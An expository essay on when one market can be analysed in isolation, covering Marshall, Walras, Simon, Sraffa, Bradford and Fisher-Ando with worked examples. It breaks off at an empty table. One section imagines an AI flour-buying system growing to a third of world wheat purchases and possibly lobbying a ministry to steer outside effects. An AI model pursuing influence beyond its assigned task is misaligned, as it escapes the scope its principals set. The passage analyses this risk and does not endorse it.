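# Large actors and the limits of analysing one market at a time

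## What it means to study one market by itself

Partial equilibrium analysis is the study of one market on the assumption that prices, incomes and rules everywhere else stay the same. Economists use it constantly, and how well it works depends a good deal on the size of the actors in the market. If a small bakery doubles its purchases of flour, the price of flour doesn't change, so an analyst working out the bakery's costs can treat that price as fixed. If a buyer of a third of the world's wheat doubles its purchases, total demand at the old price rises by a third. Farmers will not grow that much more wheat at the old price, so wheat and flour become more expensive. Some farmers plant wheat instead of barley or maize, which raises the prices of those crops too, and governments of countries where bread is a staple start to pay attention. An analyst who held the price of flour fixed for this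 buyer would be wrong about that price and would miss the effects on other crops and on governments.

### Markets, equilibrium and price takers

In *Principles of Economics* (1890), Alfred Marshall followed the French mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot in defining a market as a region where buyers and sellers deal with one another so freely that the same good soon has the same price throughout. The region can be very large. In the age of the telegraph and the steamship, Marshall already regarded the Western world as close to a single market for wheat. The common vegetables that gardeners sell in a country town were near the other end of his scale. Yet if a few of those gardeners live equally near a second town and sell wherever the price is better, prices in the two towns start to move together, and if the second town trades with London, London prices affect the first as well. The boundary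 between markets was therefore a matter of degree from the start.

A market is in equilibrium at the price where the quantity sellers offer equals the quantity buyers want. CORE Econ's *Unit 8 Supply and demand*, a chapter of a free online textbook, shows a market for second-hand books in equilibrium at $8, with 24 books sold. On the same straight supply and demand lines, owners would offer 32 books at $10 but buyers would want only 20, so the price would fall. The slopes of such lines give the elasticity of supply and of demand, the percentage change in quantity that follows a one percent change in price. Around $8, a one percent price rise cuts the number of books buyers want by about two thirds of a percent and raises the number on offer by about one and a third percent.

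Suppose that one dealer in this small market has the same share as the wheat buyer, buying 8 of the 24 books, and now wants 16 at any price. The lines then cross at about $9.33, some 17 percent higher. A little over five of the dealer's extra books come from owners who sell because the price has risen, and the rest come from other buyers who drop out. That 17 percent is the dealer's price impact, the change in price that an actor's own trades cause. A price taker is an actor too small to have a noticeable price impact. CORE Econ gives the example of a bakery whose neighbours sell identical loaves at €2.35. Its owner can sell nothing above that price and as much as she likes at it. She is also a price taker when she buys flour.

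One-market analysis can still work when an actor is large. In the 1970s the oil exporters in OPEC acted together to restrict supply and raise the price. CORE Econ points out that the price still settled where demand met the restricted supply, so the ordinary supply and demand diagram still explains what happened. The dealer's price impact could also be worked out from the book diagram, without looking at any other market. The difficulty is knowing what the disappointed buyers do with their money and whether that in turn changes the demand for books.

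### Marshall's pound and Walras's equations

Economists knew early on that studying one market by itself leaves out its connections to others. Cournot studied each commodity with other prices and other producers' incomes held constant, but then conceded that "the economic system is a whole of which the parts are connected" (quoted in MacTutor, an online archive on the history of mathematics).

Kriesler, in *Partial Equilibrium*, an encyclopedia article, uses the demand for oranges to show how much the one-market analyst puts aside. In full, the quantity of oranges that people want depends on the price of oranges P₀, the prices of all other goods P₁ to Pₙ, everybody's income Y₁ to Yₘ, and things like weather and taste:

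D₀ = f(P₀, P₁, …, Pₙ, Y₁, …, Yₘ, weather, tastes, …)

The analyst holds everything after P₀ at its present value and works with what is left:

D₀ = f(P₀)

Marshall studied one market by itself by assuming *ceteris paribus*, "other things being equal". He compared the phrase to a pound, the enclosure where a village kept stray animals. The economist pens the disturbing causes there, solves the narrow problem, and then lets them out one after another. Marshall acknowledged in his *Principles* that economists can handle a narrower issue more exactly, but that it resembles real life less.

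Which causes can be set aside depends on the period being studied, as Marshall showed with the example of fish. From day to day the weather moves the price, and general economic conditions change too slowly to matter, so they can be set aside. Suppose instead that a cattle disease makes meat scarce for a year or two and people turn to fish. The weather can now be set aside because good and bad days cancel out, and so can the number of people who grow up as seafarers, because it barely changes in two years. The extra supply has to come from sailors who stay home because fishing wages are good, and from old or unsuitable boats that their owners can adapt, so the price of fish rises. If the greater demand lasts a generation, new fishermen learn the trade, and boatbuilders and netmakers work on a larger scale and organise themselves better. Unless the fishing grounds show signs of exhaustion,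 the normal price ends up lower than it began. A one-market result therefore needs to state its period, since the same rise in demand raises the price over two years and may reduce it over thirty.

The French economist Léon Walras went at the problem from the other side. In his *Elements*, which appeared in two parts in 1874 and 1877, he wrote one system of equations for the entire economy. In modern notation, with n goods, the excess demand for each good (the amount people want minus the amount they offer) is a function of every price, and all of them must be zero together:

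eᵢ(p₁, p₂, …, pₙ) = 0 for every good i

In general equilibrium, all markets settle together and affect one another, so the price of maize appears in the equation for wheat and vice versa. As Econlib's *Leon Walras* recounts, Walras counted as many equations as unknowns and concluded that the system had a solution. (Equal numbers do not guarantee one, and later economists had to supply the proof.) To show how an economy might reach that solution, he imagined a process of groping, or *tâtonnement*, in which someone calls out prices, people state what they would buy and sell, and prices rise for goods in excess demand and fall for those in excess supply. Nobody trades until every market balances, which Econlib rightly calls highly unrealistic. The standard version still takes tastes, techniques and laws as given, so a government that changes the rules because bread has become expensive is outside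 Walras's equations as well as Marshall's diagram.

Donzelli argues in *Marshall vs. Walras on Equilibrium and Disequilibrium* that the two methods differ in more than how many markets they cover, though textbooks tend to present that as the only difference. Walras's traders take the announced prices as given and wait, while Marshall's bargain in real time and strike deals at different prices along the way. To get a definite outcome, Marshall had to assume that an extra unit of money is worth the same to a trader however much the trader has spent. Donzelli finds no formal way to extend that result to many markets at once. Marshall hoped that partial answers would eventually combine into a complete one, but if Donzelli is right, nothing in the method itself ensures that they will. An economist then can't rely on studying a few markets separately and adding up the results, which matters most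 when an actor disturbs several markets at once.

### Three meanings of "other things being equal"

Economists use the phrase for at least three different assertions, and the wheat buyer falsifies them in different ways.

It can mean that the other factors do not change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ceteris Paribus Laws* (2011), following the philosopher Gerhard Schurz, explains that a claim that more of X leads to more of Y compares two situations that differ in X but agree in every factor that X does not influence. When the bakery buys more flour, the price of maize is one of these "other things", because the bakery does not influence it. When the wheat buyer buys more, the price of maize moves, so the ceteris paribus clause, on this reading, does not cover it. Kriesler describes the same failure for goods with close substitutes or complements, where "ceteris are not paribus"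 because a change in the price of one good shifts the prices of the others, which shifts demand for the first.

*Marshall's ceteris paribus in a dynamic framework* (Cerina 2005) distinguishes two assumptions contained in "other things equal". An economist tracing the effect of a cattle disease on the fish market assumes that no unrelated shock, such as a war or a new tax, arrives before the effect has worked itself out. There is no other way to isolate the effect of a single cause. The economist may also hold constant variables that the disease itself will eventually change, such as wages in other trades. Only this second assumption becomes harder to justify as an actor grows.

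The phrase can also mean that the other factors do change but make too little difference to matter. Cerina takes this to be Marshall's real position, and Marshall's preface supports this reading, since he writes there of the forces set aside that "we do not suppose that they are inert". Philosophers made the idea more precise in responding to Milton Friedman, who had defended unrealistic assumptions on the ground that only a theory's predictions count. Musgrave (1981), in *'Unreal Assumptions' in Economic Theory*, replied that Friedman had failed to distinguish between types of assumption, one of which is that a factor's effect is negligible. Mäki, in *The truth of false idealizations in modeling*, illustrates this type with the textbook sentence "the economy is closed". The sentence is nearly always false as a description of a real country, but it may well be true as shorthand for "foreign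 trade has a negligible effect on what we are studying", and it is more likely to be true of the United States than of Finland. Whether an effect is negligible also depends on how much accuracy the user needs. A central bank forecasting inflation to a tenth of a percent cannot neglect as much as a lecturer explaining what inflation is.

An economist may also leave a factor out for convenience, because the sums are easier without it or because it comes in a later chapter. This is a reasonable way to work, but Mäki points out that such assumptions are useful because of facts about economists and their methods. Their usefulness therefore gives no reason to think that the factor is small, and someone still has to check. Mäki adds that economists seldom write down or test the conditions under which a model applies, and rely mostly on judgement. As a result, an omission made for convenience can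 be mistaken for a finding that the factor is negligible, and nobody notices until an actor appears for whom the factor matters.

### Domains and the walls between them

In the early 1960s, the American economist Herbert Simon offered a reason why effects between markets can be negligible, and one-market analysis can work, even if everything in an economy depends on everything else. Many complex systems consist of parts that interact strongly within themselves but weakly with one another. He called this property near-decomposability.

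His illustration was a building whose outer walls let no heat through. The walls between rooms insulate well but not perfectly, and flimsy partitions divide each room into cubicles. At the start every cubicle has a different temperature. After several hours the cubicles within each room are nearly the same temperature, but the rooms still differ. After several days the whole building is close to one temperature. So in the short run each room behaves almost independently of the others. In the long run the other rooms do matter, but only in the aggregate, so one temperature reading per room is enough. Albert Ando and Franklin Fisher took the mathematics further.

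Simon thought that economies were largely like this, with the price of a commodity depending appreciably on the prices and quantities of a few others and on some broad totals, such as the general price level. He made an exception for household consumption, which has strong links to almost every industry. This is a large exception, because anything that changes how much households can spend can fairly directly affect the markets for everything they buy.

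A domain is a part of the economy, such as one market or industry, that the analyst treats as a unit. Coupling is how strongly a change in one domain affects another. A domain is separable when its coupling to the rest of the economy is weak enough to ignore for the analyst's purpose and the period studied. The purpose matters because, as Simon observed, fewer systems count as nearly decomposable when more accuracy is required.

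The building also shows why an actor's size matters. The heat that crosses a wall in an hour equals a coefficient, which is a property of the wall, multiplied by the difference in temperature between the two sides. Replacing a candle with a furnace therefore sends far more heat through the same wall. Similarly, a very large buyer can move the price of maize without changing the link between wheat and maize, because it moves the price of wheat so far. The assumption that the effect on maize is negligible, which held for every earlier buyer, is false for this one. A large enough actor might also change the link itself, for instance by provoking a law that ties the two crops together.

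### An AI system with one economic task

A developer who gives an AI system a single economic task, such as buying flour for a chain of bakeries, expects the system's work to stay within one domain. This is reasonable for one chain of ordinary size, because its purchases have a negligible effect on the price of flour. But suppose the system does well, other firms adopt it, and it ends up ordering a third of the world's wheat. Its task is still to buy flour, but that domain may not stay separable from other markets as the system grows. People who say that it does not may be making any of three claims, which need different evidence.

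The effects claim is that the system's actions change prices, incomes or rules outside the domain. The claim doesn't depend on the system's aims or intelligence. A simple rule for keeping the mills full would raise the price of maize if it governed enough wheat, and an economist could test the claim with price data and no access to the system.

The modelling claim is that the system cannot plan well without a model of the world outside its market. A buyer for one bakery needs little more than a price list, but a buyer of a third of the crop will overpay if it cannot foresee how its orders affect next year's planting, or which governments will restrict exports when bread becomes expensive. It is less clear how detailed the model has to be. If Simon's account is right, the outside world affects the market mainly through a few aggregates, and a handful of forecasts might serve almost as well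 as a working model of world agriculture.

The steering claim is that the system chooses actions because of their effects outside the domain. The test is whether it would still choose an action if the outside effect disappeared. It would still order wheat if the order had no effect on maize, so the rise in maize prices is a side effect. It would have no reason to lobby a ministry against an export ban if lobbying could not change the ministry's decision, so the lobbying is steering. Large outside effects are therefore poor evidence of steering. So is a good model of the outside, since a buyer can forecast an export ban just to stock up before it. Still, the modelling claim makes steering easier to imagine, because a system that can predict how the ministry's decision will change its costs already has much of what it would need to work out which decision would suit it best.

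## When one market can be analysed alone

Analysing one market alone means treating every other market as fixed, which is reasonable for a bakery buying flour but not for a buyer of a third of the world's wheat. Most cases that economists study fall between these two, so they need conditions they can check to decide whether the approach is justified. In 2010, a lecturer at MIT called the market for a single good a "convenient fiction" and listed the ways a change in one market affects others. A higher price makes buyers poorer and leads some of them to switch to other goods, and producing the good can leave resources scarcer for other industries.

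A market can be analysed alone when changes in it have little effect on other markets. For this to hold, the good should take a small share of people's budgets, its buyers should have many alternatives but no single close one, and its producers should use only a small share of the total supply of each input. The other markets should also have no large gap between price and cost, because where such a gap exists, even a slight change in the quantity sold makes society better or worse off.

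### Small shares of the budget

Suppose that a household spends 0.1 percent of its income on salt and 30 percent on rent. If salt goes up by 10 percent, the household needs another 0.01 percent of its income to keep buying the same amount. If rent goes up by 10 percent, it needs another 3 percent, and it will probably buy less of many things that have nothing to do with housing. Economists call this general cutting back the income effect of a price rise. For the good whose price has risen, its size follows from

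ε = ε* − s·η

where ε is the price elasticity of demand, ε* is the same elasticity for a household that receives just enough money to stay as well off as before, s is the good's share of the budget, and η is the percentage change in purchases when income rises by one percent. The income effect is the last term. If η is 1, a 10 percent price rise cuts purchases through this term by 0.01 percent for salt and by 3 percent for housing.

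Income effects matter partly because they make consumer surplus a less accurate measure of what a market is worth to its buyers. Consumer surplus is the area between the demand curve and the price, which economists interpret as the difference between what people would have paid and what they did pay. The textbook chapter *Partial and General Equilibrium* explains that this measure is fairly accurate when the good takes up a small share of buyers' budgets. When the share is large, the ordinary (Marshallian) demand curve reflects both how much people want the good and how much poorer its price has made them. The Hicksian demand curve removes the income effect by showing how much people would buy if they were compensated for the price change, but nobody can observe it directly.

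The mixture often causes only a small error in the measurement. Farrow and Rose (2018), in *Welfare Analysis*, a review of how economists estimate the benefits of policies, note that many applied studies rely on a bound that Robert Willig published in 1976. In Willig's approximation, the error as a fraction of the surplus is half the income elasticity times the surplus as a share of income. For the rent rise, the error is about 1.5 percent, which most analysts would accept. But the rent rise still moves 3 percent of the household's income to its landlord, and unless the two buy the same things, demand changes in other markets. The measure of surplus can therefore be accurate even when the good is too large to assume that other markets stay as they are.

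Marshall had argued that income effects are small when a good takes a small part of spending. Vives (1987), in *Small Income Effects*, turned the argument into a theorem. In an economy with n goods, and under certain assumptions about preferences and prices, the income effects shrink at the rate 1/√n as n grows. The theorem treats the income effects on all n goods as one vector and measures its length. In the simplest case every good costs a dollar a unit, and a household with an extra dollar spreads it evenly. It buys 1/n more of each good, and the length of the vector is

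√(n × 1/n²) = 1/√n

With 100 goods this is 0.1, and with 10,000 it is 0.01. Vives also showed that the ordinary demand curve therefore gives nearly the right deadweight loss for a tax, which is the value lost when the tax prevents trades. The percentage error for a single price change goes to zero at least as fast as 1/√n. Demand curves also slope downwards once n is large enough. Theory does not otherwise guarantee this, because a strong income effect can make people buy more of a good when its price rises.

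The household still spends its whole dollar, so the n changes add up to one dollar however many goods there are, even though each change is tiny and their squares add up to very little.

Hayashi (2013), in *Smallness of a commodity and partial equilibrium analysis*, described a conceptual dilemma that arises as a good becomes smaller. The good has to be negligible to be free of income effects, but a consumer does not care about a negligible good, so it makes no sense to ask what the consumer would pay for it. The textbook demand curve therefore seems to require a good that is negligible but that people still want.

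Hayashi's solution is to treat willingness to pay as a density. A single point on a steel rod has no mass, but one can find the rod's density there by weighing shorter and shorter pieces around it and dividing by their length. Hayashi does something similar with a continuous range of commodities. Suppose that a household would pay $600 for the goods in a slice covering one percent of the range, $60 for a slice a tenth as wide, and $6 for one a hundredth as wide. The payment shrinks towards zero, but the payment divided by the width stays at $60,000. In the limit this density is well defined and has no income effect. General equilibrium then reduces exactly to partial equilibrium for an infinitely thin slice. Real goods have some width, so for them the result is an approximation, which gets worse as the good takes up more of the budget.

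### Close substitutes

Lecture notes from Ohio State University, which share the title *Partial Equilibrium* with Kriesler's article, add that the good should have no close substitutes or complements. Suppose a price rise drives $1 million of spending out of a market. If the money is spread evenly over a thousand other markets, each receives $1,000, and their prices hardly move. If it all goes to one rival good, that good's price may well rise.

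Farrow and Rose write the link between two markets as a product. If something disturbs market i by an amount zᵢ, the effect on the quantity sold in market j is

dQⱼ/dzᵢ = (dQⱼ/dPᵢ) × (dPᵢ/dzᵢ)

The first factor is the coupling between the markets, which here is how much sales in j respond to the price in i. The second is how much the disturbance changes the price in its own market. When the disturbance is an actor's own trades, this is the price impact. A price taker's price impact is practically zero, so the bakery can ignore even the closest substitutes for flour.

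An example shows how far off a one-market analysis can be when a good has a close substitute. Suppose that two goods each sell 40 units at $20. When the price of either rises by a dollar, buyers want two fewer units of it and one more unit of the other, and suppliers offer two more units of it. The government then taxes the first good at $7.50 a unit. An analyst who assumes the second price stays at $20 predicts that buyers of the first good will pay $23.75 and that sales will fall to 32.5 units. In fact, the second price rises to $21 as buyers switch to that good. This sends some of them back to the first good, whose price settles at $24, with 33 units sold.

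The frozen analysis does well for the taxed good, where it is off by 25 cents on a price rise of $4, but it completely misses the effect on the other market. Buyers of the second good pay a dollar more on each of about 41 units, so about $41 goes from them to the sellers. The deadweight loss of the tax is half of $7.50 times the 7 units no longer sold, or $26.25. The transfer in the untaxed market is therefore larger than the net loss an economist would normally report.

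*The Welfare Significance and Non-significance of General Equilibrium Demand and Supply Curves* (Thurman, 1990) examines when an analyst can recover effects like these from the first market alone. The method, which goes back to the economist Arnold Harberger, is to draw a demand curve along which the second price adjusts. In the example, each extra dollar on the first good's price raises the second price by 25 cents, so buyers give up 1.75 units per dollar instead of 2. This curve gives the correct deadweight loss of $26.25, while a curve that holds the second price fixed gives $28.13. If the two goods compete only for buyers, the change in surplus measured behind the adjusted curve combines the losses of consumers of both goods with the gains of the second good's producers.

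Corn and soybeans compete for farmland and for buyers, who use both in animal feed. Thurman found that in such cases neither the area behind the adjusted demand curve nor the area behind the adjusted supply curve measures anybody's gain or loss on its own, and only the two together give the correct total. A tax on corn and a government programme that buys corn even produce different adjusted demand curves. If both markets are competitive and the soybean market has had time to adjust, an analyst with data only from the corn market can still work out the net loss from a corn tax, but not how that loss divides between consumers and farmers.

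### Gaps between price and cost

The $41 cancels out of the total because buyers lose what sellers gain. Economists express the general rule in a formula that they associate with Harberger:

dW = Σ tᵢ dxᵢ

Here dW is the change in total welfare, measured in money, dxᵢ is the change in the quantity sold in market i, and tᵢ is the price minus the marginal cost (the cost of producing one more unit) in that market. Someone who is only just persuaded to buy one more unit values it at roughly its price, and producing it uses resources worth the marginal cost. The unit therefore adds the difference to total welfare, and the formula sums these differences over all markets. Changes in price do not appear because they only move money between buyers and sellers.

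In a competitive market without taxes or pollution, price equals marginal cost, so the gap tᵢ is zero and the market adds nothing to the sum. If a tax of $2 a unit separates price from cost, 1,000 extra units add $2,000. Pollution makes the gap negative when the price leaves out the harm, and market power makes it positive. The analyst of a small policy therefore needs to look only at markets that have a sizeable gap and respond noticeably to the policy. Farrow and Rose quote Harberger's hope that in most cases the list would be "of manageable size".

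The labour market is the obvious place where analysing one market alone can fail. Suppose that an hour's work is worth $30 to an employer and the worker keeps $18 after tax, a gap of $12. A policy that raises many prices slightly also slightly reduces what an hour's pay will buy, and some people work a little less as a result. In a country that works 100 billion hours a year, a fall of 0.01% is 10 million hours, and the loss is $120 million. The fall would be too small for labour statisticians to notice, but $120 million would be a large item in the accounts for many regulations. Farrow and Rose cite work by Lawrence Goulder and Roberton Williams, who argued that labour taxes make one-market estimates differ greatly from all-market estimates because nearly every industry hires workers.

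The formula holds for small changes. A large change is a series of small ones, and the gaps and quantities change along the way. An undistorted market still contributes nothing directly at any step, but its price moves, which shifts demand in the market where the policy acts. This is why holding the second price fixed in the two-good example led to an error of $1.88 in the deadweight loss. Cutting the tax to a tenth, or 75 cents, would cut the error to a hundredth, or less than two cents, while revenue would fall only to about an eighth. The analyst can therefore ignore the second market when the tax is small enough.

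Johansson and Kriström (2018), in *Partial equilibrium versus general equilibrium evaluations or small versus large projects*, prove that, for policies in general, the one-market and all-market rules coincide if markets are perfect and the policy is infinitesimally small. For a change of any finite size, the two rules usually give different answers, and the ordinary demand curve no longer measures what people would pay, so the analyst has to use income-compensated curves. In other work, reported by Farrow and Rose, they classify projects as small, large or mega according to how much the simple approximation leaves out. That depends on how far prices move, so a project's budget alone does not determine its class. A $100 million dam might be small in a national electricity market but large in an isolated valley.

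Governments have tended to adopt the shortcut without always stating its limits. Farrow and Rose reviewed the guidance in force in 2018 and found that American instructions from 1992 told agencies to exclude secondary effects on employment and output from measured benefits and costs, and generally to assume that resources were fully employed. European guidance from 2008 did state the conditions, noting that the primary market captures all the effects on welfare if the economy is perfectly competitive and the changes are small.

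### Sraffa and shared inputs

An industry that buys only a small share of the supply of each of its inputs does not raise their prices, so other industries' costs do not change. In *On the Relations Between Cost and Quantity Produced* (1925) and an English article the next year, the Italian economist Piero Sraffa found that this condition rules out most cases of the rising supply curve on which the usual diagram depends.

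Textbooks in Sraffa's time sorted industries by whether their costs stay constant, rise or fall as output grows, but nobody had managed to say which industries belonged in which class. Some economists blamed a lack of statistics. Sraffa suspected that the classification itself was at fault, since the same industry might have rising or falling costs depending on how widely one defines "industry" and how long a period one considers. For example, agriculture as a whole is constrained by the limited supply of land, but growers of a single kind of fruit use so little land that they can usually get more from other crops.

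He then asked whether a rising supply curve is compatible with holding other markets fixed. Suppose that wheat occupies half of a region's farmland, and that land accounts for 30 percent of the cost of growing either wheat or barley. Demand for wheat increases, farmers compete for land, and rents rise by 10 percent. Wheat now costs 3 percent more to grow, which produces the textbook's rising supply curve. But barley also costs 3 percent more to grow, although demand for it has not changed. An analyst who studies wheat alone uses the higher rents to explain the slope of the wheat supply curve but ignores their effect on barley. Some buyers can use either grain, so the higher price of barley increases demand for wheat, and the supply and demand curves for wheat no longer move independently.

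Now suppose wheat occupies only one percent of the land. The same proportional growth needs a fiftieth as much extra land, and farmers can get it by taking a little from each of the other crops. Rents rise by roughly 0.2 percent and the cost of wheat by 0.06 percent. Because rents barely change, the analyst can safely ignore barley, but the supply curve for wheat is also practically flat. Analysing one market alone gives a consistent rising supply curve only for an industry that uses the whole supply of some input, because then nobody else pays the higher price. Sraffa thought very few commodities met this condition.

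Falling costs cause a similar problem. If a firm's costs fall as the firm itself grows, it can undersell its rivals until no competition remains. If costs fall because of better roads, many other industries benefit too. Analysing the market alone requires savings that reach every firm in the industry and no one outside it, and Sraffa considered these the rarest kind. In Marshall's long-run example, a generation of high demand for fish allows boatbuilders to work more cheaply, but they presumably build ferries too, so the savings would extend beyond fishing.

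Lazzarini and Brondino explain in *Sraffa's 1920s critique and its relevance for the assessment of mainstream microeconomics* that Sraffa concluded the analysis of one competitive market is consistent only if costs are assumed to be constant. He did not think that costs really are constant. In June 1926 he wrote to John Maynard Keynes that "in reality the connection between cost and quantity produced is obvious", and that Marshall's method could not handle this connection.

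Some economists responded by turning to general equilibrium, and others turned to theories of imperfect competition. A third group tried to explain rising costs by what happens inside the individual firm, without relying on shared inputs. Lazzarini and Brondino reject this last explanation. They argue that in the short run it requires a fixed number of firms, which fits badly with competition. They are also unconvinced by either the logic or the evidence for the long-run version, which requires managers to lose control as their firms grow.

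A simpler reply is that the effects coming back from other markets are often second-order, meaning that each is the product of two small quantities. If the price of barley rises by one percent and that raises the demand for wheat by one percent of one percent, the wheat analyst can ignore the increase in demand. Sraffa granted that no two markets are perfectly independent and that slight feedback of this kind does no harm. His objection concerned the direct effect on other industries' costs, which in the example is as large for barley as for wheat.

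The reply is a good defence for someone who wants to predict the price of wheat, and the two-good example supports it, since holding the other market fixed led to an error of only 25 cents. It does not help someone who wants to know how the wheat industry affects barley growers. Sraffa's logic also does not establish how often the direct effect is large. That is a question of fact, and the answer depends on how many industries have inputs that are mostly their own, such as an ore with a single use or land that suits only vines. Sraffa may have underestimated their number.

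### One town's tax

The barley grower would at least notice a 3 percent rise in costs, but outside effects can also be too small for anyone to notice and still add up to a large sum. The American economist David Bradford (1978), in *Factor prices may be constant but factor returns are not*, found that when one small place taxes capital, the owners of capital as a group bear the tax, with the burden spread over investors everywhere. Economists had generally presumed that owners of capital do not bear such a tax. They reasoned that capital that can move will leave unless it earns as much after tax as it would elsewhere, and that the place is too small to affect what capital earns elsewhere. Metcalf and Fullerton (2002), in *The Distribution of Tax Burdens*, describe Bradford's result as a reversal of this presumption.

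Imagine 1,000 identical towns, each with $1 billion of capital. Capital can move freely between towns, but the total amount is fixed. One town starts to tax the capital within its borders at 1 percent of its value a year. Some capital leaves, so the capital that remains is scarcer and earns more before tax. The capital that leaves goes to the other 999 towns and slightly lowers what capital earns there. Capital stops moving when the return after tax is the same everywhere.

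Call the number of towns N, the capital in each town K, the tax rate τ, and the fall in the common after-tax return δ. In the taxed town, the return before tax has to rise by τ − δ. In each of the others it falls by δ. Because the towns are identical, equal changes in return go with equal movements of capital, at least for small changes. The capital that leaves one town has to equal the capital that arrives in the rest:

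τ − δ = (N − 1)δ, and so δ = τ/N

With 1,000 towns and a tax of one percentage point, the return falls everywhere by 0.001 of a percentage point. Someone with $100,000 invested loses a dollar a year. But the fall applies to all the capital in all the towns:

δ × NK = τK = 0.00001 × $1,000 billion = $10 million

This $10 million is as much as the tax would raise if no capital left the town. It doesn't depend on the number of towns. With a million towns, each investor would lose a thousandth as much per dollar, but a thousand times as many dollars would be invested, so the total loss would be the same.

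The tax also affects workers and landowners. Those in the taxed town cannot move as easily as capital can (in this example they cannot move at all). They now have less capital to work with, so wages and rents fall, and for a small tax they lose about $10 million in total. Workers and landowners in the other towns have slightly more capital to work with and gain about $10,000 a town, or close to $10 million in total. The taxed town's treasury also collects about $10 million, so the gains and losses roughly cancel.

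The gains and losses do not cancel exactly once a noticeable amount of capital moves. If the taxed town loses a tenth of its capital, the tax raises about $9 million, and the town's workers and landowners lose about $9.5 million. Owners of capital still lose $10 million, and workers and landowners elsewhere still gain about $10 million. The net loss is half a million dollars, which is the deadweight loss of the tax.

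The older presumption was right about the town itself, whose workers and landowners lose about as much as its treasury gains. A mayor who studied only the town would learn this but miss the $10 million that passes from investors to workers and landowners elsewhere. An economist who looked only at total welfare would miss it too, because transfers cancel out in dW.

The example assumes that people don't save less when returns fall, and that capital can move. If they do save less, the total stock of capital shrinks over time and workers bear part of the burden. Harberger found in 1962 that the American corporate income tax probably falls on all owners of capital, including those with nothing invested in corporations, because capital moves between the corporate sector and the rest of the economy. Metcalf and Fullerton point out that the burden may stay with corporate capital if it cannot leave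 the corporate sector. The one-market answer is then closer to the truth, because the sectors are only weakly linked.

An economist who looked for the tax's effect in any one of the other 999 towns would not find it, because returns on capital vary by far more than a thousandth of a percentage point for other reasons. Whether these undetected effects matter in total depends on how quickly each one shrinks as the number of markets, N, grows. Feedback that passes through two weak links shrinks roughly as 1/N², so its total over N markets is about 1/N, which approaches zero as N grows. The investors' losses in each market shrink only as 1/N, so their total is the same however many markets there are. The same is true of the household's extra dollar when it is spread over n goods. Feedback can therefore be ignored when it is this small in each market, but other effects that are negligible in every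 market can still add up to as much as the tax that caused them.

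## How weak links between markets build up over time

Effects too small to notice in any one market can add up across many markets and over time. If expensive wheat raises the price of maize only slightly each month, an analyst of the wheat market can ignore maize for a few months, but perhaps not for a few years. Fisher and Ando (1962), in *Two Theorems on Ceteris Paribus in the Analysis of Dynamic Systems*, asked when an analyst can study one part of a changing system as if the rest were constant. They saw this problem throughout social science, where economists study one country with little regard for the rest of the world and each discipline takes as given what neighbouring disciplines try to explain. If the neglected variables respond in ways that matter, the results may have little relevance to real problems.

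### Weak links in both directions

Both theorems concern systems whose state in one period depends on their state in the period before. Let p(t) be a list of all the prices in an economy, each measured as a deviation from its normal level. Then

p(t+1) = (P* + εC) p(t)

where P* contains the effects of prices on one another inside each market, C contains the pattern of effects between markets, and ε is the strength of those effects. If ε is zero, the markets have nothing to do with one another.

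The first theorem, from Ando and Simon's *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems* (1961), covers systems whose parts have only weak effects on one another in either direction, like the rooms in Simon's building. Iwasaki and Bhandari describe four stages in the behaviour of such a system in *Formal Basis for Commonsense Abstraction of Dynamic Systems*. Suppose the wheat market has two prices, for bread wheat and pasta wheat, and soon after a disturbance the pasta wheat price is 1.2 times as far from normal as the bread wheat price. In the first stage, the two prices adjust to each other almost as if no other market existed. In the second, their distances from normal reach the ratio of 1.2. In the third, the maize market has had time to affect both wheat prices through the weak links, but it moves them together, so the ratio stays close to 1.2. In the last stage, the slowest pattern of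 adjustment in the whole economy determines how everything moves.

The theorem therefore guarantees less in the long run than in the short run. At first, an analyst who ignores maize gets the level of wheat prices and the ratio between them approximately right. Later, the ratio is still approximately right, but the level may be wrong. Fisher and Ando point out that this lets the analyst represent all the wheat prices with a single index once maize has to be taken into account.

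For this to work, Iwasaki and Bhandari require a small ε and also require that differences inside any market die out faster than any market as a whole returns to normal. If the gap between bread wheat and pasta wheat took longer to close than the maize market took to recover, a single index would describe the wheat market badly.

### Strong influence in one direction

The second theorem covers systems in which one part strongly affects another but the reverse effect is weak, as with the flour market and a single bakery.

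Fisher and Ando used arms races as an illustration. In their model, each government chooses its stock of weapons in response to its rivals' earlier stocks. Two small neighbours, for instance, might respond to two superpowers as well as to each other, while the superpowers respond mainly to each other. An analyst can study the superpowers alone, and then treat their weapons as given when studying the neighbours. This would be exact over any length of time if the neighbours had no effect on the superpowers. If the effect is weak, it is a good approximation in the short run. Over longer periods the levels may drift away from the forecast, but the stocks within each race still come to move in proportion, so the analyst can again use one index for each race.

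Purely one-way influence is probably rare. Fisher, in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, considered it unlikely in a model of an entire economy, but thought it might occur when a modeller separates a small group of equations from the rest. The equations describing a price taker form such a group.

### Wheat and maize

A model with two prices shows how quickly weak links can build up. Let x be the number of dollars by which a tonne of wheat costs more than normal, and let y be the same for maize. On its own, the wheat price loses half of any deviation in each period, while the maize price loses only a tenth. Because buyers can switch between the two grains, a high price for one raises the price of the other a period later by a fraction ε of the deviation:

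x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + εy(t)

y(t+1) = εx(t) + 0.9y(t)

In period 0, something raises the price of wheat by $1 while maize is at its normal price. An analyst who ignores maize predicts that wheat will be 50 cents above normal in period 1, 25 cents in period 2 and 3.1 cents in period 5.

If ε is 0.01, this forecast stays good for as long as the deviation is likely to matter, and it is never wrong by more than 0.03 cents. In period 13 it is badly wrong in percentage terms, but the price of wheat is almost normal by then. The analyst expects wheat to be 0.012 cents above normal, and the true figure is 0.028 cents. Most of that deviation has come back from the maize market, which recovers more slowly.

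If ε is 0.1, the forecast fails while the deviation is still noticeable. In period 5, wheat is 5.9 cents above normal instead of the forecast 3.1, so nearly half of the deviation is feedback from maize. In period 10, it is 2.4 cents above normal instead of 0.1.

With a still larger ε, the prices may never return to normal, although each would do so on its own. A deviation of $1 in the wheat price adds up to 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2 dollars over all periods. A fraction ε of this, or 2ε dollars, passes to the maize price. Each dollar added to the maize price adds up to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 dollars over all periods, so the 2ε dollars become 20ε. A fraction ε of that passes back to the wheat price, so the original dollar returns as 20ε² dollars. The amount shrinks with each round trip if 20ε² is less than one, but if ε exceeds √0.05, or about 0.22, it grows each time and both prices grow without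 limit.

The last two columns below show the total extra cost, over all periods, to someone who buys a tonne of the grain in each one.

| ε | Round trip, 20ε² | Wheat price in period 5, above normal | Total extra cost of wheat | Total extra cost of maize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
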